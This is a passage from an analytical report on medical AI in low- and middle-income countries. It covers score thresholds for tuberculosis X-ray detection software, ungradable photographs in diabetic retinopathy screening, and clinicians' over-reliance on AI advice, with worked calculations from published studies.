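Programmes that want to set their own threshold can follow WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. Calibration requires the same X-rays and sputum results as local validation, so one study can serve both purposes.

The cost of a study depends mainly on how common tuberculosis is. A study needs 138 people with the disease if sensitivity is 90%, and the table shows how many people WHO expects a programme to enrol to find them. The costs and durations are based on the toolkit's assumed price of $13 per Xpert test and its example of a site that runs ten tests a day, 20 days a month.

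| Prevalence of tuberculosis | People to enrol | Cost of Xpert tests | Duration at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 690 | $8,970 | 3.5 months |
| 10% | 1,380 | $17,940 | 7 months |
| 2% | 6,900 | $89,700 | Nearly 3 years |
| 0.5% | 27,600 | $358,800 | 11.5 years |

A busy hospital clinic could manage this, but a village programme could not. WHO warns that the cost may be prohibitive where prevalence is below about 1%. Its cheaper option is a case–control study of 138 people with tuberculosis and 138 without, which can use existing X-rays and test results. These records have to come from patients similar to those who will be screened, because a threshold that catches 90% of cases at a tuberculosis clinic would catch a smaller share in a village campaign.

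Carnimeo and colleagues regard the toolkit as the most rigorous approach but think it takes more time, money and research skill than some programmes have. A slow study may also be out of date by the time it ends, because a new software version or X-ray machine can shift the scores.

Once the data are collected, staff upload each person's score and test result to an online tool, along with the population size, the prevalence and the price of a test. For every possible threshold, the tool lists the missed cases, the false alarms, the total cost of testing and the cost per case found.

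The toolkit's worked example is a fictional prison service where 3% of prisoners have tuberculosis and a test costs $20. For every 100,000 prisoners, a threshold of 10 misses 14 of the 3,000 cases, and testing costs $1.83 million, or $614 per case found. A threshold of 99 reduces the total to about $63,000, or $327 per case found, but misses 93% of the cases, leaving about 2,800 sick prisoners undiagnosed. Anyone who looked only at the cost per case would choose the second threshold. WHO points out that the calculation assigns a clear monetary cost to unnecessary tests but none to missed cases.

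The tool also reports Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Some researchers pick the threshold where the index is highest, to balance the two measures. But the index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity, even though the two involve very different numbers of people. In villages with seven sick adults and 993 healthy ones in every 1,000, a programme that follows the index implicitly accepts up to 142 false alarms to catch one more case. In a clinic where 228 of every 1,000 patients have tuberculosis, it accepts only about three.

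### Thresholds from an earlier survey

Many countries have run a national tuberculosis survey and kept the X-rays. Running the software on those images is much cheaper than starting a new study. In *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest x-ray interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues (2024) set out to derive thresholds from Lesotho's 2019 survey, which was difficult because more than 33,000 participants had no sputum result.

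Reither and colleagues set the thresholds for their trial in Lesotho and South Africa using survey data, with a statistical correction for untested people. They had matched the surveys to their X-ray machines, so they could expect a sensitivity of about 90% in both countries. Yet the software referred 30.2% of participants in Lesotho for Xpert testing and only 9.3% in South Africa.

Some of that gap may reflect differences between the participants. Those in Lesotho had a median age of 46, compared with 35 in South Africa, and 9.5% of them had worked as miners, compared with 1.3%. But the researchers concluded that old survey data are suitable only if the X-ray machines are identical or the scores have a similar distribution. Before adopting a threshold, a programme can X-ray a few hundred people and check whether the share scoring above it is close to the share in the survey.

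### Low scorers whom nobody tests

Surveys and screening programmes have to make assumptions about the people they did not test, and Sung and colleagues worked out how much those assumptions matter. Their teams set up tents beside health centres and in busy places such as markets around Kampala, and X-rayed 52,835 people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms. At first they asked for sputum only from people who scored above 0.5. Over five months they lowered the threshold to 0.1, partly to use the available laboratory capacity. Even then, 83% of participants scored below the threshold and had no sputum test.

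For their main estimate, the researchers assumed that 0.1% of these low scorers had tuberculosis that Xpert would detect, based on another Ugandan study that had offered Xpert to everyone. They also tried other values, up to 0.3%. The first row of the table, calculated from their results, gives the sensitivity a programme would report if it ignored the low scorers.

| Assumed share of low scorers with tuberculosis | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 |
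|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| 0.3% | 65.6% | 74.5% |

To see why the figures fall so far, suppose that 100 people have tuberculosis under the 0.1% assumption. About 79 of them score 0.5 or more, 11 score between 0.1 and 0.5, and 10 score below 0.1. If the true rate among low scorers is three times as high, those 10 people become 30. At a threshold of 0.5, the software still finds 79 people, but out of 120 instead of 100, so sensitivity falls from about 79% to 66%. Specificity stays at about 94.8% for a threshold of 0.5 and 83.6% for 0.1, because 20 more people with tuberculosis barely change the number without it, which is in the tens of thousands.

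It is hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth. The 0.3% figure is the estimated prevalence for all of Uganda, and people with nearly clear X-rays ought to have less tuberculosis than average. But the teams chose places where they expected a lot of tuberculosis, and they diagnosed it in 0.7% of everyone they X-rayed. Only testing some of the low scorers would resolve this. Until then, a programme like this one should describe the sensitivity of the default threshold as between 65% and 80%, or slightly more if very few low scorers are ill.

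Counting the low scorers also has a large effect on specificity. In three earlier evaluations of the same generation of qXR, specificity ranged from below 50% to 62% at a sensitivity of 90%. Sung and colleagues attribute these low figures to the evaluations covering only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays. A programme that screens everyone who comes will see many people with clear lungs, so the specificity of 83.6% is probably a better guide to the number of tests it will need.

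Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would roughly triple referrals, from 54 to 169 per 1,000 people. The extra tests would find far fewer cases than those done at the 0.5 threshold. Among people tested, one in eight of those who scored 0.5 or more had a positive result, compared with one in 83 of those who scored between 0.1 and 0.5.

### Equal yield per test

A programme with a fixed number of tests can sometimes find more cases by giving different groups different thresholds. Suppose that the lowest-scoring young men it tests have a 4% chance of tuberculosis and the lowest-scoring older women have a 1% chance. Moving 100 tests from those women to young men with slightly lower scores would find about three more cases. The programme can keep gaining in this way until the lowest scorers it tests in each group have the same chance of being ill. In symbols, each group g should have the threshold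 t for which

p_g(t) = 1/N

where p_g(t) is the chance that a person in that group with a score of t has a positive Xpert test, and N is the number of tests the programme is willing to spend on one more case.

Sung and colleagues applied this rule to four groups, with N set at 50 and then at 100. For each group, they fitted a curve to the test results in which the chance of a positive result could only rise with the score. They set the threshold at the score where that chance reached 2% or 1%. They then compared these thresholds with a single threshold that wrongly flagged the same number of healthy people.

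| | 50 tests per case | 100 tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for men aged 15–39 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Threshold for men aged 40 and over | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Threshold for women aged 15–39 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Threshold for women aged 40 and over | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Sensitivity with these thresholds | 76.9% | 85.1% |
| Single threshold for everyone | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Sensitivity with the single threshold | 75.0% | 83.5% |

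Older women get the highest threshold because a high score is weaker evidence of tuberculosis in an older woman than in a young man. The programme found tuberculosis in 1.2% of men and 0.3% of women. The disease was about equally common in younger and older people, but 26% of those aged 40 and over scored at least 0.1, compared with 9% of younger people, probably because other lung conditions become more common with age.

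The gain is small, about two more people found for every 100 with tuberculosis, and may be even smaller. The difference at 50 tests per case barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). It was not significant when the researchers counted the faintest positive Xpert results as negative, or when they included everyone from the first five months. Dividing people by age alone did not consistently help. The researchers also used the same participants to choose and test the four thresholds, which gives four adjustable thresholds an advantage over one.

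The thresholds are uncertain, even though they are given to two decimal places. Nine of the 367 men who scored between 0.3 and 0.39 (2.5%) had a positive test. This is already above the 2% target, although the fitted curves put the men's thresholds higher, at 0.47 and 0.53. Few people score in the middle of the range, so a few results can change a threshold substantially.

Sung and colleagues expect thresholds by age and sex to cost very little to introduce, since staff already record both. If the software can apply them automatically, trying them carries little risk. If a nurse has to look up the right threshold for each person, a few mistakes a day could cancel the benefit. Thresholds based on HIV status and previous tuberculosis might be more useful, but the researchers did not test them, and nearly half of the participants did not know their HIV status or had no recent test.

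Equal yield also raises an objection of principle, because it finds the most cases for a given number of tests but does not give every sick person the same chance of a diagnosis. Fourteen of the 93 women with positive tests scored between 0.5 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.89, nearly all the older women among them would go untested, while men with the same scores would be tested. A programme could instead set each group's threshold to reach 90% sensitivity, as Worodria and colleagues did in their comparison of countries and patient groups. That treats sick people equally, but it uses more tests on the groups in which the software is worst at telling sick people from healthy ones, so it finds fewer cases overall.

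### Adjusting the threshold during screening

The screening programme that Carnimeo and colleagues followed in Manila started with a rough threshold and adjusted it as results came in. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, ran it from a truck with an X-ray machine in Tondo, one of the world's most crowded urban districts. Anyone who reported symptoms had a sputum test whatever their score, so the threshold mattered only for people without symptoms.

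Before the software arrived, radiologists on site referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for Xpert. The team ran CAD4TB on the same people's X-rays and ranked the scores from highest to lowest. The 224th score was 27.03, so a threshold of about 27 would refer as many people as the radiologists had. The team chose a slightly lower threshold, 25, to be cautious.

This method is quick and made the software easier for staff to accept, but it matches only the number of referrals. The software and the radiologists could each refer 35% of people and disagree about many of them. The radiologists also may not have been catching most of the cases at their usual referral rate.

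The laboratory also limited referrals from the software to 30 a day. The truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the programme could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks, the software referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, at a threshold of 25. At a threshold of 28, it would have referred 29. Staff at first resisted any loss of sensitivity, but the Xpert results by score suggested that the higher threshold would miss few cases, and the team switched to it. The excess of two or three referrals could easily have been chance, but the team had reason to be careful. Many people in Tondo move around for work, and staff worried that they would be gone before a late result arrived. If a low threshold creates a backlog, the programme may therefore treat fewer people even though it diagnoses more.

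After nearly eight months, the team broke down the test results by score. Only 1.5% of samples from people who scored 28 to 31 were positive, compared with 3.5% for scores of 32 to 35. A higher threshold would therefore avoid many tests and miss few cases, so the programme raised it to 32 in July 2023. We can use the published counts to calculate how many cases that change missed and how many more would have been missed at higher thresholds.

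| Change in threshold | Xpert tests saved | Known cases lost | Tests saved per case lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 32 | 402 | 7 | 57 |
| 32 to 36 | 290 | 11 | 26 |
| 36 to 40 | 271 | 8 | 34 |
| 40 to 50 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| 50 to 60 | 215 | 39 | 6 |

The team stopped at about the point set by the Ugandan rule of 50 tests per case. Raising the threshold to the maker's default of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests in total, but the last step of that increase would have saved only six tests for each additional case missed.

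With the threshold at 32, the programme referred 24.7% of people instead of 32.6%, and the share of tests that were positive rose from 15.2% to 17.4%. But the programme also found fewer cases, 42 per 1,000 people screened, down from 49. The seven known cases in the table would explain a fall of only about one per 1,000. The rest may be due to chance, the truck may have visited neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis, or the higher threshold may have missed more people than the team expected.

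The programme had no way to find out. It knew about the seven cases only because it had tested people who scored 28 to 31 while the threshold was 28. Once it raised the threshold, it stopped testing most people in that range, and it had never tested most people who scored below 28.

With the threshold at 28, the software referred 2,608 of 7,994 people, and the programme found 392 cases among them. As a rough calculation, if 0.1% of the 5,386 people not referred had undetected tuberculosis, the programme missed about five people and its sensitivity was 99%. If 1% did, it missed about 54 and its sensitivity was 88%. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97%, but they calculated these among people who scored above the threshold, so the figures don't account for cases missed below it.

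Iterative adjustment is still the most practical method for many programmes. It needs no separate study and starts to find patients at once. It also works well for matching referrals to the laboratory's capacity, because staff can change the threshold when an Xpert machine breaks down or a campaign brings in more people. To learn about missed cases, a programme also has to test some people who score below the threshold.

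### A blood test for scores in the middle

With a single threshold, someone who scores just above it gets the same test as someone who scores 99. Reither and colleagues tried to use fewer Xpert tests by adding a cheap blood test for people with mid-range scores. The blood test measures C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation, and staff can do it on the spot with a drop of blood.

The researchers applied two sets of rules to each of their 20,023 participants. With CAD alone, anyone who scored above the threshold for about 90% sensitivity had an Xpert test. The combined approach had a lower threshold, set for about 95% sensitivity, and an upper one, set for about 95% specificity. People below the lower threshold had no further test, and people above the upper one went straight to Xpert. Those in between had a CRP blood test, followed by Xpert if the result was above 5 mg/L.

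Of the 73 people with tuberculosis found by one or both approaches, CAD alone found 69 and the combination found 60. This loss of 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 23) exceeded the 10 points that the researchers had decided beforehand to accept.

The combination was also more expensive, at $7,486 per case found compared with $5,454. It used about 2,800 Xpert tests instead of 4,500, but staff had to do more than 6,600 blood tests. The blood test may have worked poorly because many of the cases were at an early stage, when people may have little inflammation. Of the 100 participants with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis by the end of follow-up, 46 had none of the main symptoms.

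The researchers also estimated that giving everyone an Xpert test, without any CAD, would have cost $6,961 per case, which is less than the combination and 28% more than CAD alone. Testing everyone would also have found more people. A programme that can get enough cartridges should at least consider whether it needs a threshold.

A programme in Nigeria used a second threshold to look for cases that Xpert had missed. Staff followed up people who had a CAD4TB score of 80 or more but a negative Xpert result from a single sputum sample. According to the 2026 review *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis*, they found 11 cases in addition to the 174 that Xpert had detected. Testing a second sample from someone with a very high score may be a better use of a cartridge than testing a first sample from someone who barely reaches the referral threshold.

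### Who should choose

Every threshold implies how many tests or referrals are worth making to find one more case, even if nobody has stated the number. The Manila programme gave up one known case for every 57 tests it saved. Sung and colleagues used 50 tests per case for their main analysis and 100 as an alternative, while the rural South African project accepted about 200 referrals for each additional case. The right number depends on how much harm a missed case does and what else the programme could do with the tests, so more data on accuracy would not identify it.

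A person with tuberculosis whom the programme misses may become seriously ill and infect others. Some staff in Manila were not too worried about this, because they expected anyone with the disease to come back when symptoms appeared or persisted. That expectation is less reassuring where the nearest clinic is a day's journey away, or for people with advanced HIV, who can deteriorate quickly. A programme that considers a missed case more dangerous in one group can lower the threshold for that group and accept more tests per case found.

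A false alarm does much less harm, usually a wasted cartridge, some laboratory time and an anxious wait. The harm rises sharply when the laboratory is full, because one person's unnecessary test then delays another patient's result. A clinic with idle Xpert machines should therefore lower its threshold until it is using them, as the team in Uganda did.

The software's manufacturer is badly placed to choose the threshold because it neither pays for the tests nor treats the people the software misses. Nguyen and colleagues say the programme should decide, based on prevalence, its aims and testing capacity. This is usually the national or district tuberculosis programme, which should state openly how many tests it is willing to run to find one more case. Laboratory staff can tell the programme how many tests they can run, and an analyst can convert that number into a threshold score.

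Patients should have a say in the threshold too, because they bear most of the harm when a programme misses their illness. For the Manila study, researchers interviewed ten health workers and five managers and officials, but no patients.

Clinic staff need some freedom to move the threshold within agreed limits, for example when a machine breaks down. They should record the date, the old and new thresholds, the software version and the reason, because nobody will be able to interpret the programme's results later without this information. If they have to keep raising the threshold, they should tell the health authority, which can expand laboratory capacity when clinic staff cannot. During the Manila project, the programme bought two more Xpert machines and hired a technician for each, which increased the laboratory's capacity.

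## Getting usable images in ordinary clinics

A threshold only helps patients whose images the software can read. Digital chest X-rays are usually readable. In the seven-country comparison, CAD4TB gave no valid result for roughly 2% of people. In retinal screening, the figure is often 20% or more. A retinal camera sends light in through the pupil and records the light that comes back out, so when the pupil shrinks in a bright room, the photograph comes out dark or blurred. Eye drops can widen (dilate) the pupil, but many programmes use cameras designed to work without them. A cataract, which clouds the lens, can spoil a photograph even with drops.

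### From eye hospitals to ordinary clinics

Google's retinal software did well in an early test on 3,049 patients at two Indian eye hospitals, Aravind and Sankara Nethralaya, in 2016 and 2017. It was used to detect referable retinopathy, which usually means moderate or worse disease, or signs of swelling at the centre of the retina. In *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, a review of 81 studies, Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues (2023) report sensitivities of 88.9% at one hospital and 92.1% at the other, and specificities of 92.2% and 95.2%. A later audit, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, also found high accuracy. But eye hospitals have staff who photograph retinas all day, and most clinics do not.

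A study in Mumbai came closer to ordinary conditions, using a smartphone-based camera and software that ran on the phone itself. It enrolled 231 people and reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 88.4% among the 213 with gradable images. The confidence interval for sensitivity, 78% to 100%, implies that only 15 of those 213 had referable disease. If two of the other 18 people also had it and nobody referred them, sensitivity among all 231 was 88%.

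Conditions were harder for Google's tool in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics there. Before the tool arrived, nurses emailed photographs to an eye specialist, and the reply typically took one to two weeks. The software could give a result during the visit, but its designers had set it to reject poor images. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs that looked healthy to them.

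*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), the accuracy study that ran alongside, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software had a sensitivity of 91.4% for vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its results. Its specificity was almost the same as theirs. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, including people with ungradable images or poor eyesight. Software that reads photographs as well as a specialist could therefore still send many people to hospital because their images are ungradable.

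The problem persists in newer deployments. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports an ungradable share of 58.3% for a later Thai programme that used Google's software. That programme began without eye drops and introduced them after three months.

### Comparing products on a low-cost camera

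*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a health service in northern India tested several products on its own equipment before choosing one. The researchers invited five companies. One declined, and another, whose product had US approval, dropped out after early results showed low specificity. The researchers ran the other three products on photographs of 500 eyes from 250 people with diabetes, taken with a low-cost camera and without pupil-dilating drops.

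The products gave very different results on the same images. Human graders found retinopathy in 133 eyes, while the product labelled AI-1 reported it in 446. AI-2 and AI-3 missed between 30% and 40% of the affected eyes but raised few false alarms. The researchers chose AI-3, and its maker trained it for four months to grade severity, detect swelling and recommend referrals. The researchers then installed it at a community health centre in Moga district, Punjab.

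| AI-3 | Validation, 2021 | Routine use, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes photographed | 500 | 686 |
| Ungradable according to human graders | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Ungradable according to the software | 0% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity for any retinopathy | 68.4% | 64.7% (published as 99.6%) |
| Specificity for any retinopathy | 96.0% | 99.6% (published as 64.7%) |

The published sensitivity of 99.6% for routine use cannot be right, because human graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes and the software found it in only 124. The published accuracy figures are all consistent with each other if the researchers accidentally swapped sensitivity and specificity. On the corrected figures, sensitivity did not improve after the extra training, although Duggal and colleagues credit the training with a large gain.

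Many of the missed eyes had mild disease that would not need a referral. The software missed 23 of 109 eyes with referable retinopathy, a sensitivity of 78.9%. It was much worse at detecting swelling at the centre of the retina, which it found in nine of 34 affected eyes.

The software also accepted photographs that it should probably have rejected. Human graders judged 50 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the software gave a result for 46 of the 50. Based on the published counts, it recommended referral for three and cleared about 43. Patients could therefore be reassured by photographs that the graders could not assess.

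Other clinics can copy this method, but they cannot use the ranking to choose a product because the researchers did not disclose which company made AI-3. Cleland and colleagues had warned that anonymous comparisons would have limited value for this reason. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a more recent comparison of four named commercial products on the same Tanzanian images: Medios AI, MONA, Ophtai and SELENA+.

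### Counting people without a usable image

Most of the studies that Cleland and colleagues reviewed left ungradable images out of their accuracy figures, so those figures show only how well the software reads gradable images. A clinic also needs to know what proportion of its patients with retinopathy will reach a specialist, which can be very different from the reported accuracy.

Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a smartphone camera with offline software in the general outpatient department of a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. Of 1,589 adults, 391 (25%) had no usable image. Of these, 232 had an eye condition that made a usable photograph impossible, usually a dense cataract, and the other 159 had no gradable eye.

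The researchers measured accuracy in the remaining 1,198. The software caught 10 of the 11 people with referable retinopathy and raised four false alarms. The table shows these results recalculated to include the 391 people, assuming five of them had referable disease.

| | 391 people left out | 391 people referred | 391 people sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counted | 1,198 | 1,589 | 1,589 |
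| People with referable disease | 11 | 16 | 16 |
| People referred | 14 | 405 | 14 |
| People with disease among those referred | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 93.8% | 62.5% |
| Specificity | 99.7% | 75.2% | 99.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 71% | 4% | 71% |

Referring everyone without a usable image keeps sensitivity high but multiplies referrals by almost 30. Sending them home adds no referrals but misses six of the 16 people with disease. No clinic can achieve the published figures, because they combine the high sensitivity of the first policy with the few referrals of the second.

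Five cases is a guess, but the study gives some support for it. Among people who already knew they had diabetes, 35% had no gradable eye, compared with 10% of the others. Eight of the 52 known diabetics with a gradable eye had referable disease. At that rate, about four of the 28 without a gradable eye would have it too. If ten of the 391 people had referable disease, sending all 391 home would reduce sensitivity to 48%.

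Later examinations can help estimate how many people with ungradable images have retinopathy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable. At the next screening, 10% had retinopathy, 62% did not, and 28% still had ungradable images. The share with retinopathy at that point was therefore between 10% and 38%, depending on how many of those 28% had it. A programme in Africa or South Asia could calculate this range for its own patients by screening people with ungradable images again.

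Even a study that includes ungradable images can overstate how well software detects disease. A Zambian test of SELENA+ on 1,574 people defined a referable case as significant disease or an ungradable image, and found a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 89.0%. Suppose software finds 80 of 100 people with disease, and both it and the human graders reject the images of another 100 people. Under this definition, the study would report a sensitivity of 90%, because all 100 rejections count as correct detections. A clinic reading such a result should ask for the sensitivity for disease alone.

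### Taking a better photograph

A bad photograph is easiest to retake while the patient is still in front of the camera, so many products check image quality automatically and alert the operator at once. In a community programme in India that used handheld cameras without pupil-dilating drops, two graders judged only about three-quarters of images gradable. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model trained to make the same judgement so that a camera could warn its operator.

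An automatic image check with too strict a threshold causes needless referrals, as the Thai nurses suspected. In one deployment covered by the review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, the software rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. The software referred 41% of cases, compared with 24% for manual diagnosis. If the threshold is too lenient, patients are cleared on the basis of useless photographs, as happened in Moga. A clinic can find out whether its check is too strict or too lenient by asking a specialist to review samples of accepted and rejected images.

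A retake rule limits how many times staff can repeat a poor image. In Liberia, the limit was two further attempts. Taking a photograph usually took less than a minute, and the software processed it in about five seconds. If a quarter of eyes needed both extra attempts, the rule would add at most about 100 minutes of work for every 100 patients. That is a noticeable part of a working day, but much less than the time patients would spend on unnecessary trips to hospital.

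A dark room makes the first attempt more likely to succeed. At the Indian sites, bad lighting and power problems initially made 26% of images ungradable. Duggal and colleagues sealed the windows and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils widened naturally. They also improved the seating and equipment, and the ungradable share fell to about 4%. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from darkness, but a dark room is cheap and several patients can wait in it together.

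Operators need more practice with the camera than with the software. In Tanzania, a medical photographer learned to use the AI system in under an hour. Duggal and colleagues gave their optometrists 15 days of training in taking good images. They report that agreement between the software and human graders on image quality improved as the optometrist at Moga gained experience. That evidence is weak, because the kappa calculated from their counts is about 0.14 for the whole period, but they report 0.69.

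Eye drops produce better photographs, but they take around 20 minutes to work and blur vision for several hours, so patients may need help getting home. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a Sri Lankan study of human graders, counted every ungradable eye as a referral. For every 1,000 eyes without retinopathy, drops reduced unnecessary referrals from 296 to 108 for one grader and from 238 to 85 for the other. Sensitivity barely changed. Drops therefore mainly spare healthy people a hospital visit, at least in a programme that already refers everyone with an ungradable image.

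A Rwandan trial gave dilating drops only when an image was ungradable and the pupil was narrower than 2.5 mm. This is a sensible default for a busy clinic, since most patients avoid the wait. The drops won't help people with dense cataracts, who made up 198 of the 232 people in Liberia whose eyes could not be photographed.

### Referral when the photograph still fails

Once retakes and drops have failed, the safest rule is to refer the patient, but this adds work for eye clinics that are already short of staff. Tanzania has 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with a global average of 31.7, according to *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024). A rule that sends a quarter of all patients to hospital could use up appointments that people with confirmed retinopathy need.

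Some of these referrals are still useful, because whatever spoiled the photograph may need treatment. In Liberia, 218 people attended the eye centre after a referral for a poor image or another eye problem. Doctors found cataracts in 88 of them, glaucoma in 35 and referable retinopathy in ten. One of those ten had an ungradable photograph, so nobody would have found the disease without the referral. A programme that counts only retinopathy would record most of the cataract patients as false alarms, even though surgery might restore their sight.

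Many people who are referred never attend. The 218 who attended in Liberia were 29.5% of those referred. If the same share of the 405 people in the worked example went to the eye centre, four or five of the 16 with referable retinopathy would see a specialist. In Moga, the team referred 64 people and could confirm that nine had sought care, five of them at places with no eye service. The most common reason people gave for not going was the harvest.

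Giving people their results immediately improved attendance in the Rwandan trial. Software screened everyone, and researchers randomly assigned 275 people with referable retinopathy to hear the result either at once or three to five days later. Among those told at once, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of the others. The researchers excluded ungradable images, so the trial does not show whether people will travel to hospital because a photograph failed. A failed photograph is probably a less persuasive reason to go than a diagnosis.

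A larger trial in Tanzania enrolled 2,378 people at screening programmes across 24 hospitals. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that 35.9% of people with referable disease attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks after AI screening and immediate counselling, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. People in the standard group usually received their results by phone weeks later. Because the trial tested the software and face-to-face counselling together, the software alone may not explain the difference.

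### Cameras, X-ray film and weak connections

A photograph that looks good to a nurse may still differ from those the software was trained on. Developers trained one Indian product, VISUHEALTH-AI DR, on photographs taken with pupil-dilating drops. When researchers tested it on community images taken without drops, its sensitivity for referable retinopathy was only 72%. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* found lower accuracy in older people, possibly because cataracts and small pupils had reduced image quality.

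The camera adds further variation. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* used images from Thailand's national programme, whose cameras ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels. Some regulators approve software only for particular camera models, so a clinic should check that its camera is approved before buying the software. Buying a new camera to suit the software could cost more than choosing different software.

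Clinics that photograph X-ray film with a phone for CAD face a similar problem. The pictures may include reflections, uneven brightness or cropped edges, so the score may depend partly on how someone held the phone. A programme can measure this effect without X-raying anyone twice by printing digital X-rays onto film, photographing the prints, and comparing the scores for the photographs with those for the originals. If all the scores move by a similar amount, a new threshold may be enough. If they change unpredictably, the programme needs a better way to copy the films or should stop using CAD on them. This check cannot detect faults in the film machine, such as poor exposure, so the clinic would still need to compare scores from its own films with sputum results.

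Slow internet can undo the main advantage of retinal software, which is giving patients a result during the visit. Google's tool sent each image to a remote server. At one Thai clinic with a poor connection, staff could screen only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

The Tanzanian programme avoided this by choosing software that runs on a laptop, partly because sending patients' images abroad without a formal agreement would have broken the country's data privacy law. The team also required European or US approval, compatibility with its existing camera, and published results from an African population. It chose SELENA+ on these criteria, and the supplier installed the software remotely in two to three hours.

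Offline processing narrows the choice of products because some companies fear that a lost or stolen laptop would expose their code. It also requires a computer powerful enough to run the software. A clinic that cannot process images offline could store its photographs and upload them overnight, when the connection may be faster. Patients would then wait for their results, and the Rwandan trial suggests that fewer of them would see a specialist.

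## Keeping clinicians from following wrong advice

A clinician decides what to do with the software's result, and most programmes count on that clinician to catch its mistakes. But people tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias or over-reliance. They also sometimes reject correct advice, which is called under-reliance.

A clinic usually buys software because its staff lack some expertise, but they need much the same expertise to notice the software's mistakes. *Chest radiograph reading and recording system* (Henostroza, Harris and colleagues, 2016) reports that clinical officers with limited training read the vast majority of chest X-rays in Zambia. Even specialists follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an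 AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Checking advice also takes time. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) asked 36 frontline health workers in Lagos, Nigeria, how long they usually take to answer a patient's question. Half said five minutes or less. A nurse working at that pace has time to read a language model's answer but little time to look up the guideline behind it. People defer to advice more when it is harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

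A health worker who spots an error may still lack the standing to overrule the tool. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, for *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. One said that her supervisor had scolded her over a typing mistake in front of 15 colleagues, and that she had then stopped asking about her mistakes. She would probably hesitate to overrule software from the health department, since she might have to take the blame alone if she were wrong.

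### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers measure both errors by giving people cases with known answers and making some of the advice wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Wadhwa and colleagues showed each health worker four mock chatbot answers and asked whether she would follow them. Two answered clear questions, such as when to give a vaccine, and two answered contested ones, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. In an American study, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses gave 21 written cases each to 59 nurses and nine physicians from an online panel (*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 2026).

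| Participants | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community health workers, clear questions | 84.7% | 58.7% | 26.0 |
| Community health workers, contested questions | 85.5% | 61.7% | 23.8 |
| Nurses and physicians, written cases | 83.5% | 50.0% | 33.5 |

A clinic that records only how often staff agree with the software will learn almost nothing about how often they follow its wrong advice. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. Staff who behave like the health workers in the first row would follow 805 of the 950 right answers and 29 of the 50 wrong ones, so they would agree with the tool 83% of the time. If they rejected every wrong answer, that rate would fall only to 80%.

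In the same example, staff catch 21 errors but reject 145 right answers. Whether their check does any good depends on how often the tool is wrong. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, o the rate of over-reliance and u the rate of under-reliance, then checking beats following the tool blindly only when

e × (1 − o) > (1 − e) × u

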